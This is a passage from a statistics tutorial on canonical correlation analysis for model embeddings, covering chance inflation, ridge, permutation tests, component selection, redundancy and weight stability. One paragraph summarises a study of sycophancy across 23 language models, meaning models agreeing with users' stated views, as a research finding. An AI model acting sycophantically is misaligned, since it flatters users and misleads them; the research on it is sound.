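Another way to deal with chance correlations is to fit the weights on some items and compute the correlation on others. The chance patterns that CCA fitted in the first set will not recur in the second. If labels and embeddings are unrelated, the held-out correlation averages 0, with a standard deviation of about one divided by the square root of the number of test items. Unlike an ordinary canonical correlation, it can be negative.

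Chance correlations can be much higher in the fitting data than in test data. For the spoken words that Pasad and colleagues analysed with the smaller speech models, the formula gives a chance level of 0.63 in the fitting data without regularisation. On about 700 test segments, a chance correlation would usually be within 0.08 of zero. This difference explains why classical CCA did so poorly on new patients in the breast cancer data.

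Held-out correlations are too low on average, because weights fitted to a limited sample are never quite the best ones. Correlations measured on the fitting sample itself are too high on average, and the true value usually lies between the two. Near-duplicates can inflate the held-out correlation if one copy is in the fitting set and another is in the test set, so each group of near-duplicates should go entirely into one set. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best test score needs a further set of items to check it.

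Ridge regularisation reduces overfitting during the fit. It replaces $C_{UU}$ in the whitening step with $C_{UU} + \kappa I$, which adds a constant $\kappa$ to the variance of every embedding dimension, and it can do the same for the attributes. Ordinary whitening scales every direction to variance 1, including those in which the embeddings barely differ. With ridge, a direction of variance $v$ has variance $v/(v+\kappa)$ after whitening. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, a direction of variance 1 keeps 91% of its whitened variance, but one of variance 0.01 keeps only 9%. CCA then needs much larger weights to use the second direction, and the ridge term penalises large weights.

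A ridge penalty also makes the calculation possible when there are more dimensions than items. With ridge and held-out sentences, Guo and colleagues could have included Llama 2 in the CCA step without first reducing its 4,096 dimensions.

With $\kappa$, the result is no longer invariant to rescaling a dimension of the embedding, because rescaling changes that dimension's variance relative to $\kappa$. Rotating the embedding still changes nothing. The singular values are also no longer the correlations, so the researcher has to compute the correlation between the two variates directly. The formula for the chance level no longer applies, but a permutation baseline still works if every shuffle goes through the same procedure, including the choice of $\kappa$. That choice needs data outside the test set, as in the speech studies.

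### Chance similarity between models

The same inflation affects comparisons between two models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so some of the similarity could be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a range of similarity measures, including several based on CCA.

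They first generated pairs of unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. The average canonical correlation peaked where the number of dimensions was about equal to the number of items, then declined in proportion to items divided by dimensions. It probably declined because the average runs over all dimensions, although only $n-1$ of the correlations can differ from zero. Those correlations are all 1 when there are more dimensions than items. PWCCA, the weighted average common in speech studies, rose towards its maximum of 1 and stayed there. SVCCA barely changed, because it first reduces each table to a fixed small number of dimensions.

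To correct any such measure, the researchers shuffle the pairing at least 200 times and put the true score and all the shuffled scores in order. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at the 95% position in this list. The calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the true score. It is 0 for anything up to the threshold and 1 for perfect similarity. Take a first canonical correlation of 0.37 for the film users, where the threshold would be about 0.13, and a hypothetical one of 0.90 for the OpenAI sentences, where it would be about 0.87. The calibrated scores are 0.28 and 0.23, so the lower correlation is actually further above chance on this scale.

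Calibration must also account for any selection among scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons even for random data. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers together and record the highest score each time. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still gave inflated results. The same problem arises when a study looks for the layer most correlated with a set of labels.

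They then repeated the comparison behind the Platonic hypothesis on 1,024 images with captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each similarity measure, they correlated the scores with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
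| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The last measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. SVCCA, also tested on the smaller set, lost its upward trend too.

The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. The result for neighbours is clear. The claim that global similarity shows no systematic increase is slightly too strong, since correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not negligible. All 204 pairs also remained significantly more similar than chance. The growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared, but the evidence for that comes mainly from CKA, not CCA.

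### Noise in the embeddings themselves

Using more items lowers the chance level, but it cannot remove noise that a model learned from its training data. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) studies how much two networks agree when they learn the same task from separate noisy datasets. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, not the number of items compared later.

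For a simple linear network, they derived the agreement exactly. Each network's representation reduces to a single direction, so the correlation between the two is also their canonical correlation. With $\alpha$ training examples per input dimension and a signal-to-noise ratio of $s$, it is

$$\frac{s}{s + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} \quad (\alpha > 1), \qquad \frac{\alpha s}{s + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \quad (\alpha < 1)$$

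If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation falls from 0.8 with five examples per dimension to 0.5 with two and 0.09 with 1.1, then rises to 0.17 with half an example per dimension. It is lowest at one example per dimension, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Less noise always increases the correlation.

Non-linear networks trained on real data followed the same pattern. Umar and Laio measured the networks' agreement by nearest neighbours because linear measures such as SVCCA can miss curved structure. Networks that performed better on new data did not always agree more closely. The study did not use attribute labels, but this kind of noise would also weaken a label's correlation with an embedding. So when canonical correlations rise during training, as they did in the film recommender, part of the rise could come from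 the embeddings becoming less noisy.

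## Choosing and combining the components

CCA between 81 suffixes and the 300 dimensions of word2vec produces 81 correlations, each with its own weights. A researcher separately chooses how many embedding dimensions to include, how many components to compute, and how many of those to interpret.

Only the number of dimensions kept changes the correlations. Dropping dimensions lowers the chance level, but it can also remove a real relation. Computing fewer components changes any average over the components but not the components that remain, since the SVD finds the same first ten whether or not the software returns the other 71. The number of components to interpret depends on how many are above chance, recur on new items and are strong enough to matter.

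Studies vary a lot in how many correlations they use and how they combine them. QVEC-CCA uses only the first. In *Compositional Fusion*, Guo and colleagues plot the first 10 for the WordNet comparison and the first 20 for suffixes. Other studies average all the correlations, as many as the smaller table allows, with equal or unequal weights.

### Dimensions kept before CCA

SVCCA (singular vector CCA), the variant that Raghu and colleagues used to compare networks, first reduces both tables. An SVD of each table gives its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. SVCCA generally keeps enough of the top components to explain 99% of the variance, then runs ordinary CCA on them. This drops the low-variance directions, many of which are mostly noise in neural networks. CCA alone would not give them less weight, because whitening gives every direction the same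 variance.

This is riskier with labels, because a direction with very little variance can still carry information about an attribute. In the earlier eight-item example, dividing $u_1$ by 10 reduces its variance from 2 to 0.02 but leaves its correlation with $a_1$ at 0.707. The other dimension, $u_2$, then has 99.6% of the variance, so the 99% rule drops $u_1$ and with it all the information about $a_1$. The label table should not go through this step, because the rule would tend to discard rare attributes. An attribute present in 1 of every 200 items has a variance of only 0.005, compared with 0.25 for one present in half the items.

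The reduction also makes CCA less invariant. Rescaling each neuron's output, as batch normalisation does, cannot affect ordinary CCA. But Raghu and colleagues found that the SVCCA similarity between batch normalisation layers and the layers before them was slightly below 1, because rescaling changed which directions accounted for 99% of the variance.

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, compared the final-layer vectors that Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both text and images, produced for about 2,100 words with and without an image. They kept only ten principal components from each table of vectors. The canonical correlations stayed high with blank and random-noise images but fell markedly with photographs, the last few almost to zero. Chance would raise the first correlation to only about 0.14 in tables of this size, so inflation is not a concern. But the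 comparison covers only the ten directions with the most variance in each table, and photographs may have changed the other directions more or less than these. The last canonical correlation also does not correspond to the tenth principal component, since each canonical component can mix all ten.

### One number from many correlations

The SVCCA similarity is the plain mean of the correlations,

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$$

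where $m$ is the number of directions in the smaller table. Raghu and colleagues describe the divisor as the size of the smaller layer. If 99% of the variance needs only some of a layer's directions, $m$ has to be the number of directions kept, or the result is no longer an average of the correlations.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), the usual score in speech studies, replaces the equal weights. Let $h_i$ be the embedding variate of component $i$, scaled to variance 1, and $u_j$ the $j$-th embedding dimension. Then

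$$\alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\operatorname{cov}(h_i, u_j)\right|, \qquad \text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

so a component counts for more if its variate covaries strongly with the original dimensions. In the eight-item example, the correlations are 0.894 and 0.707 and the weights are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$. PWCCA is 0.82 and the plain mean is 0.80. If $u_1$ were ten times as large, its component would dominate and PWCCA would fall to 0.73, although neither correlation had changed. Rotating the embedding axes can change PWCCA too, because the formula adds absolute values dimension by dimension. The weights can also come from the label table, which would make them equal here and return the plain mean. A study should therefore report which table supplied them.

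Suppose two embeddings, X and Y, have these four correlations with the same labels:

| Summary | X: 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Y: 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First correlation | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean of the first two | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mean of all four | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Weighted mean, weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Weighted mean, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

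X is better for testing whether any combination of attributes is readable, while Y is better for measuring how well the embedding captures four independent distinctions. Averaging three components instead of two reverses the ranking, so the researcher should choose how to summarise the correlations before seeing the results. PWCCA can favour either embedding depending on where its variance lies, and in practice X and Y would usually have different weights.

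Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report both the first correlation and the mean in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. They compared 23 language models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. For each model, they selected the neurons that best predicted sycophantic answers and kept the principal components that explained 90% of those neurons' variance. They then ran CCA between every pair of models on the same examples, setting the number of CCA components to the smaller of the two models' principal component counts. The first correlation averaged 0.938 and the mean correlation 0.515, so the models shared at least one direction very closely and the others much less.

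Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The first correlation was still 0.667, while the mean dropped to 0.222. They rightly conclude that a high first correlation is weak evidence of anything specific to sycophancy, and that the mean is a stronger test. The random neurons probably correlate mainly because both models respond to the same properties of the text, such as its length or topic. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that CCA finds such correlations in finite samples of unrelated features, but with 6,678 examples, chance would produce a first correlation of only about 0.24, even with 100 dimensions per model.

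The mean correlation is hard to compare across models because some needed only 2 principal components and others as many as 22, so it averages 2 correlations for some pairs and around 20 for others. A mean over a fixed number of components would be easier to compare, as would the full list of correlations.

### Testing the components in order

Statisticians usually test canonical correlations in sequence. They first test whether all the true correlations could be zero, then whether all except the first could be, and so on until a test fails. The Wilks statistic for step $k$ combines the $k$-th correlation with all the later ones:

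$$W_k = -\left(n - \frac{p+q+3}{2}\right) \ln \prod_{i=k}^{m} \left(1-\rho_i^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $p$ the number of independent attribute columns and $q$ the number of embedding dimensions. Bartlett showed that $W_k$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(p-k+1)(q-k+1)$ degrees of freedom if the remaining true correlations are all zero and the data are normal.

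For embedding X, with four attributes and, say, six dimensions, the test gives:

| Correlations tested | 5% threshold | $W_k$ with 100 items | $W_k$ with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 36.4 | 186.9 | 1,986 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 336 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

With 100 items, the sequence stops after two components. With 1,000 items and the same correlations, all four are significant.

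Roy's largest root uses only the square of the strongest remaining correlation, $\rho_k^2$, and compares it with a different set of published thresholds. Both sets of thresholds assume normal data, and Winkler and colleagues warn that the Wilks test is especially sensitive to outliers, such as the few 1s of a rare attribute.

Shuffling removes this problem and works with either statistic. Which statistic is better depends on how the relation is spread over the components. Winkler and colleagues simulated tables of 16 and 20 variables with 100 items. When the tables shared one strong component, Roy's statistic detected it in 58% of datasets and Wilks's in 42%. When they shared eight weaker components, Wilks's statistic detected the first of them in 83% of datasets and Roy's in 37%. Wilks's statistic is probably the better default for a table of many suffixes or concepts.

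In the simulation with eight shared components, even Wilks's statistic found a third component in only 13% of datasets. The number of significant components shows how many relations the sample is large enough to detect, and the true number may be much higher.

### Why later components need a different shuffle

The simple shuffle is invalid for the second component. It compares the true second correlation with the second correlation from each shuffled pairing, but shuffling destroys all relations between the tables, including the one the first component has already captured. The comparison should be with data that have only one real relation.

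Suppose that gender and age had exactly one true relation with the film users' embeddings, with a correlation of 0.37. The other six components would then be due to chance, and the highest of their correlations would average about 0.114. In shuffled data, all seven components are due to chance, and the second-highest correlation averages about 0.106, with a standard deviation of 0.006. By a rough calculation, the meaningless second component would therefore pass a 5% test against the shuffled data about 40% of the time.

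The stepwise procedure that Winkler and colleagues propose removes the earlier components before shuffling:

1. Run CCA on the true pairing and replace the columns of both tables with their canonical variates. The wider table has more columns than there are variates, so add further combinations of its columns until it contains everything it did before.
2. To test component $k$, delete the first $k-1$ variates from both tables.
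3. Shuffle the rows of what is left, run CCA again, and compute the Wilks or Roy statistic from this new set of correlations.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and calculate the p-value as in the simple permutation test.
5. Replace each p-value with the highest p-value up to that component.

Step 5 is a closed testing procedure. If the p-values for three components are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.03, the adjusted values are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.20, so only the first component is significant at the 5% level. Without the adjustment, a weaker correlation could be significant when a stronger one was not. The usual correction for the false discovery rate does not prevent this, since it also uses the unadjusted p-values. The adjustment keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% when the labels and embeddings are unrelated.

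Winkler and colleagues checked the procedure on 2,000 simulated datasets with 100 items and unrelated tables of 16 and 20 variables. The table shows the percentage of datasets with a false positive:

| Procedure | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Any component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rate | 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Simple shuffle | 4.70 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 18.30 |
| Simple shuffle, adjusted p-values | 4.70 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
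| Stepwise, adjusted p-values | 4.70 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.70 |
| Stepwise, without the added columns in step 1 | 91.35 | 60.40 | 26.70 | 91.35 |

The intended false positive rate for component 2 is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, because the sequence reaches it only after a false positive on component 1. Adjusted p-values appear to correct the simple shuffle in the last column only because these tables had no real relation. When the first component is real, as in the film example, its test correctly succeeds and so no longer limits false positives in later components.

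The bottom row shows the effect of a programming shortcut that leaves out the added columns. The 16 variates from the wider table are the combinations that best match the true pairing, and without the added columns there are no other directions in the shuffled data. Leaving out just four columns produced false positives in 91% of datasets. The film embeddings have 50 dimensions and only seven variates, so the shortcut would leave out 43 columns.

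### Nuisance variables

Researchers may want to know whether suffixes relate to word2vec embeddings beyond what word frequency explains, or whether concepts relate to sentence embeddings beyond what sentence length explains. Partial CCA, a common method for this, regresses these nuisance variables out of both tables and runs CCA on the residuals. The correlations are correct, but a permutation test that shuffles the residuals is invalid, even for the first component.

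Removing $R$ nuisance columns (counting the column of 1s that centring removes) leaves both tables in the same $n-R$ dimensions. Shuffling the rows of one table moves it partly out of that space. The true pairing therefore has fewer dimensions to fit than the shuffled ones, so its correlations are higher even if the tables are unrelated. With 20 nuisance variables, Winkler and colleagues found a false positive rate of 97% for 100 items, 42% for 200, 12% for 500 and 8% for 1,000.

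Their remedy is to express the residuals in $n-R$ new coordinates, one per remaining dimension, and shuffle those. This brought the error rate back to about 5% at every sample size. The Huh–Jhun version mixes all the items. The Theil version leaves out as many items as there are nuisance variables but keeps each new row tied to one original item, so it is the one to use when near-duplicates or recordings from the same speaker have to stay together.

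With 6,040 film users and only a few nuisance variables, omitting the correction would do little harm. The correction would be essential for the suffix table if a researcher removed the effect of the root with a separate column for each root, because those columns could use up a large share of the 15,342 dimensions.

Binary data caused no problems in the simulations, with or without nuisance variables, but the columns had 1s for about 20% of items. With nuisance variables and a continuous distribution that produces very extreme values, the error rate was 14.7% under the Huh–Jhun correction and 10.7% under Theil's. Very rare attributes could plausibly have a similar effect, so dropping or merging them before a test of this kind would be sensible.

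### Reading a plot of real and shuffled correlations

In the plots in *Compositional Fusion*, the true pairing of labels and embeddings has a higher correlation than every shuffled pairing at each component shown. After the first component, this comparison is only descriptive and does not establish that there are 10 or 20 separate relations.

The suffix comparison shows that the later points can be misleading. Its chance level is about 0.21 for the first correlation and roughly 0.18 for the tenth. A tenth correlation of 0.19 from the unshuffled data would probably beat every shuffled tenth correlation, but if the first nine correlations reflected real components, chance alone could easily produce it.

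A safer way to read such a plot is to draw a horizontal line at the 95th percentile of the first shuffled correlation. Components above the line are significant. Winkler and colleagues confirm that this comparison is valid but conservative after the first component, so some real components will fall below the line.

The second component of the film data, whose weights Guo and colleagues interpreted, would probably pass. Its correlation is three times the shuffled level, or around 0.3, and the threshold would be about 0.13.

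### Held-out correlations and weak components

Another test is to compute each component's correlation on held-out items. Unlike the correlations in the fitting data, these need not be in descending order. If the fourth is much higher than the third, the order in the fitting data was partly due to chance.

Held-out correlations do not fully separate the components, because if the first pair of weights is poorly estimated, later pairs capture some of the same relation. A useful check is the correlation between the first variate of one table and the second variate of the other, which is exactly zero in the fitting data. If it is far from zero on test items, the two components are better treated as a group.

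Held-out correlations also help identify components that are statistically significant but too weak to interpret. With 1,000 items, the fourth component of embedding X passed the Wilks test with a correlation of 0.1. Its two variates share 1% of their variance, so an item's score on the label variate barely predicts its score on the embedding variate. Such a component could come from a minor bias in how the researchers chose the items. No standard minimum exists, but a study can set one in advance, such as a held-out correlation of 0.3 (9% shared variance).

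Even a strong component can be hard to interpret alone when another component has a similar correlation. If the two correlations are 0.62 and 0.60, for example, a slightly different sample may mix the components in new proportions, changing their weights even though the pair as a whole is stable. Repeating the fit on random halves of the data shows whether this happens. When the question is about one attribute, it is simpler to run CCA with that column alone, which gives only one component.

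### A defensible order of steps

1. Choose the question and the summary first. Use the first correlation to detect any linear relation, a mean over a fixed number of components to compare embeddings, and single-column CCA for individual attributes.
2. Remove redundant label columns and calculate the chance level for the planned number of items and dimensions.
3. Keep all the embedding dimensions if the chance level is low enough. Otherwise, reduce them without using the labels, and repeat the analysis with at least one other cutoff. If the labels influence the cutoff, every shuffle has to repeat the choice.
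4. Set aside test items, keeping near-duplicates together.
5. On the remaining items, remove any nuisance variables, apply the reduction from step 3 and compute every component.
6. Run the stepwise permutation test with adjusted p-values and stop at the first component that fails.
7. Compute held-out correlations for the components that passed, and discard those below the minimum set in advance.
8. Interpret a component on its own only if its weights recur across random halves of the data. Interpret components that mix with each other as a group.
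9. Report the full list of correlations with their chance levels, including the components left uninterpreted.

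## What the size of a correlation and its weights mean

Suppose a component has a canonical correlation of 0.95 and recurs on new items. The squared correlation, 0.90, is the share of variance that the two variates have in common. The component can explain a much smaller share of the embedding's variance, because the embedding variate is only one weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions. If that variate accounts for 1% of the embedding's variance, the component explains 0.90 × 1%, or 0.9%, of it.

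### Shared variance and explained variance

In 1968, Stewart and Love proposed a redundancy index that makes this calculation for every component. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) sets out the steps. Let $\ell_{jk}$ be the loading of embedding dimension $j$ on component $k$, meaning the correlation between that dimension and the embedding variate. With $q$ dimensions, the redundancy of the embedding for component $k$ is

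$$\text{Rd}_k = \rho_k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \ell_{jk}^2$$

The average squared loading is the share of the embedding's variance that the variate captures, and $\rho_k^2$ is the share of the variate's variance that the attributes predict. The product of these two shares, summed over all components, equals the average $R^2$ from regressing each embedding dimension on all the attributes.

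The index can also measure how much of the attribute table the embedding explains, and the two values may differ greatly. For example, an embedding might have ten uncorrelated dimensions, only two of which are related to a pair of uncorrelated attributes. With the correlations from the eight-item example, 0.894 and 0.707, the embedding explains 65% of the variance in the attributes, but the attributes explain only 13% of the variance in the embedding.

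For embeddings, the index should weight each dimension's $R^2$ by that dimension's variance. Loadings are correlations, so the unweighted index gives a dimension that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, and its value depends on the choice of axes. In the eight-item example, the unweighted total is 0.65 for the original dimensions and 0.71 for the mixed dimensions $v_1$ and $v_2$. The weighted total is 0.71 for the original dimensions and stays the same under any rotation.

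Johansson and Narayan (1973), in *Bimultivariate Redundancy Maximization*, related four measures of 234 male students (three test scores and socioeconomic status) to the students' college plans, interest in physical science and interest in office work. The first canonical correlation was 0.61, so the variates shared 37% of their variance, but the component explained only 17% of the variance in plans and interests.

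CCA maximises the squared correlation, which is only one of the two factors in the redundancy index. Johansson and Narayan therefore searched for weights that maximised the redundancy of the first component directly, but this raised the redundancy only from 0.171 to 0.179. The difference could be much larger for embeddings, where some directions have hundreds of times the variance of others.

Redundancy is also less prone to inflation by chance. If labels and embeddings are unrelated, $p$ independent attribute columns explain on average $p/(n-1)$ of the embedding's variance, however many dimensions it has. For the 2,458 sentences with 47 concepts, that is 1.9%, whereas the first canonical correlation with OpenAI's embeddings would reach about 0.87 by chance. A direction with low redundancy can still be important, because later stages of a model may depend on a direction with little variance.

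### Why rare attributes have low correlations

The correlation for a yes/no attribute also depends on how common the attribute is. Take the embedding direction that best separates items with the attribute from items without it. Let $D$ be the distance between the two group means along this direction, measured in standard deviations within the groups. If a share $p$ of the items has the attribute, the difference between the means contributes a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$, and the spread within the groups contributes 1. The squared canonical correlation for this attribute alone is then

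$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{1 + p(1-p)D^2}$$

which follows from the link with discriminant analysis. The table shows what happens if the distance stays at $D = 2$ and only the frequency changes, assuming that both groups are normally distributed with equal spread:

| Share with the attribute | Correlation $R$ | Area under the ROC curve | Items above the midpoint that have the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
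| 50% | 0.71 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.5% |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random item with the attribute lies further along the direction than a random item without it. It stays at 0.92 because the embedding separates the groups equally well in every row. So a correlation of 0.20 for a rare attribute can reflect the same separation as one of 0.71 for a common attribute.

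The lower correlation matters in practice, as the last column shows. If 1% of items have an attribute and someone tries to pick them out using the midpoint between the group means as a cutoff, 95% of the items selected will be false alarms. The area under the curve is the better measure of how well the embedding separates items with the attribute from those without it, while the correlation is closer to a measure of how well a person could label individual items.

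Some suffixes in the word2vec comparison occur in as few as 10 of 15,342 words. With $D = 2$, such a suffix would have a correlation of 0.05, well below the 0.14 that any single column reaches by chance with 300 dimensions. To reach 0.71, its words would have to lie 39 standard deviations from the rest.

Frequency also affects which attributes CCA combines. Suppose ten suffixes each occur in 2% of words, no word has two of them, and all ten shift the embedding by two standard deviations in the same direction. Each suffix alone has a correlation of 0.18 with that direction, but the sum of the ten label columns has a correlation of 0.62. The first components therefore tend to describe broad classes, such as nouns against other words, even if the embedding also separates individual suffixes well.

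### Weights and loadings

An attribute's weight is its coefficient in the weighted sum, called the variate, so it describes how the variate changes when that attribute changes and the others stay the same. Its loading is the correlation between the attribute and the variate. The weight and loading can differ sharply when attributes are correlated with each other.

Suppose half the sentences in a dataset mention a film genre, half mention a theatre name, and 90% mention both or neither. The two columns then have a correlation of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the embedding have one dimension, whose correlation with genre is 0.60. The table gives the results for three possible correlations with theatre name, with the weights applying to columns scaled to variance 1:

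| Embedding's correlation with theatre name | Weight, genre | Weight, theatre name | Loading, genre | Loading, theatre name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.42 | 1.21 | −0.27 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, theatre name has a weight of zero and a loading of 0.80. Once we know whether a sentence mentions a genre, the theatre name adds nothing, but sentences with a theatre name still have high values because most of them also mention a genre. In the last row, the weight is negative, although sentences with a theatre name have higher values on average than those without.

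The theatre name's weight depends on the 10% of sentences that mention one concept without the other. With 100 sentences, the weight's standard error would be about 0.22, so sampling error alone could explain the difference between the middle row and either of the others.

It makes sense to report both loadings and weights, because loadings describe which items lie at each end of a component, while weights show which attributes add information beyond the others in the table. If a researcher leaves out a relevant attribute, its effect can show up in the weights of attributes that are correlated with it.

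### Signs and rotations

A component's overall sign is arbitrary, so Winkler and colleagues warn that CCA cannot establish the direction of an effect. Reversing the sign does not change which attributes go together, but if a researcher averages weights over repeated fits, a perfectly stable component can average to zero because half the fits have the opposite sign. The usual remedy is to choose one attribute and reverse any fit in which its loading is negative.

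Components with similar correlations pose a harder problem. Suppose one component contrasts women with men, with a correlation of 0.40, and another contrasts younger with older users, with a correlation of 0.38. If we rotate both pairs of variates by an angle $\theta$, the first new pair has the correlation

$$\rho_1 \cos^2\theta + \rho_2 \sin^2\theta$$

Rotating the components by 45 degrees gives a correlation of 0.39, which is 0.01 below the maximum. The rotated components contrast young women with older men, and young men with older women. With 6,040 users, the standard error of a correlation of 0.40 is also about 0.01, so CCA could easily return a mixture of the two descriptions. If the second correlation were 0.20, the same rotation would lower the correlation by 0.10, and substantial mixing would be unlikely.

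### The second component of the film data

In *Compositional Fusion*, Guo and colleagues plot the attribute weights for the film users on the second component but not the first. They give no numerical values or confidence intervals.

The positive weights on "female" and "age 18" (users aged 18 to 24) in the 2025 analysis suggested a contrast between young women and older men, but they could also reflect a mixture of separate gender and age components. If the first two correlations are roughly 0.37 and 0.32, as their ratio to the shuffled level suggests, they are close enough for some mixing. Only a plot of both components could show how much mixing there is.

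The sign of a single weight is also hard to interpret here. Only the differences between the seven age weights are meaningful, so "age 18" can have a positive weight in one program and a negative one in another.

Loadings would avoid this ambiguity but bring back the effect of frequency. If a group's average position on a variate is $m$ standard deviations from the mean, its loading is $m\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the group's share of the users. A group with 4% of the users and $m = 2$ has a loading of 0.41, while a group with 30% of the users and $m = 1$ has a loading of 0.65, so the less extreme group would look more important.

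A clearer plot would show the average embedding variate for each of the 14 combinations of gender and age, on both components, with confidence intervals and group sizes. Group averages don't depend on how the software handles redundant columns. Readers could see whether one component separates men from women at every age and whether the other orders the age groups.

### How many items stable weights need

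The best evidence on the stability of CCA weights comes from brain research, where CCA relates brain scans to behaviour. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) generated artificial data with known weights and measured how closely CCA recovered them. Its accuracy depended mainly on the strength of the true correlation and the number of samples per feature, counting the features in both tables.

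For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to detect the relation at least 90% of the time and keep errors in the correlation, weights and loadings below 10%. Brain-behaviour studies typically have about 5 samples per feature. Estimating loadings took about as much data as estimating weights, so switching to loadings does not solve the problem of having too few samples.

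A statistically significant correlation is not evidence that its weights are reliable. Helmer and colleagues compared CCA weights from non-overlapping groups of real people, using 100 principal components on each side. In the Human Connectome Project, with about 1,000 people, the weights from different groups had little in common, even though the association was significant. In the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, they were nearly identical.

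Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, show how severe the problem can be. They repeated the method of a prominent study that had used CCA to divide depression into four subtypes. Their data covered 187 patients, 17 symptoms and 150 measures of brain connectivity, or just over one patient per variable. As the original method required, they had selected those 150 measures from a set of 37,675 because they correlated with symptoms.

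In this replication, the first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, but they averaged 0.07 and −0.07 on patients left out of the fit. Leaving out a single patient changed the loadings dramatically. Because the replication used a different group of patients, it does not prove that the original subtypes were spurious, but it shows that the method can produce near-perfect correlations with meaningless loadings.

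Detecting a relation takes less data than estimating its weights. In another analysis of the UK Biobank, *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, held-out correlations rose significantly above those of shuffled data with samples of at least 487 people. The embedding studies described earlier vary widely on the measure that matters for weights:

| Comparison | Items | Independent columns, both tables | Items per column |
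|---|---|---|---|
| Film users, gender and age | 6,040 | 57 | 106 |
| Words, WordNet embedding | 25,781 | 320 | 81 |
| Words, suffixes | 15,342 | 381 | 40 |
| Sentences, SBERT | 2,458 | 431 | 5.7 |
| Sentences, OpenAI | 2,458 | 1,583 | 1.6 |

By this standard, the weights for the film users are probably stable, apart from any mixing between components. The weights for OpenAI's sentence embeddings would be almost as unreliable as those of Dinga and colleagues.

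The threshold of 50 items per column does not apply exactly to embeddings. Embeddings often correlate more strongly with labels than brain scans do with behaviour, and stronger correlations need fewer items. Standard large-sample theory for normal data implies that the squared error of the weights is proportional to $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$, so a true correlation of 0.6 would need roughly 9 items per column. Helmer and colleagues also used the larger of the two tables' weight errors. When the label table has far fewer columns than the embedding, the error in the attribute weights will usually be the smaller one.

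Other differences make the threshold too low. Helmer and colleagues simulated normal data with a single shared component, and they expect later components to need more data. They also assumed the shared direction held a fair amount of each table's variance, which may not be true of an embedding. Rare attributes are the biggest concern. If a suffix occurs in 10 words, its weight depends mostly on those 10 words, even when the dataset has 40 words per column. Near-duplicate sentences also add less information than the same number of distinct sentences.

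### Checking the weights

Bootstrap intervals show how much each weight depends on the particular sample. The researcher draws items at random with replacement, keeping near-duplicates together, until the new sample is as large as the original, then refits CCA. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the researcher aligns the signs and matches the components across the refits. The middle 95% of each weight's values then gives an approximate interval.

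The bootstrap fails when items are scarce, because a resample contains on average only 63% of the distinct items. For OpenAI's embeddings, a resample would have about 1,550 distinct sentences for 1,583 columns, so around 30 of the canonical correlations would be exactly 1 whatever the labels were. The researcher would have to reduce the dimensions or add a ridge penalty before bootstrapping.

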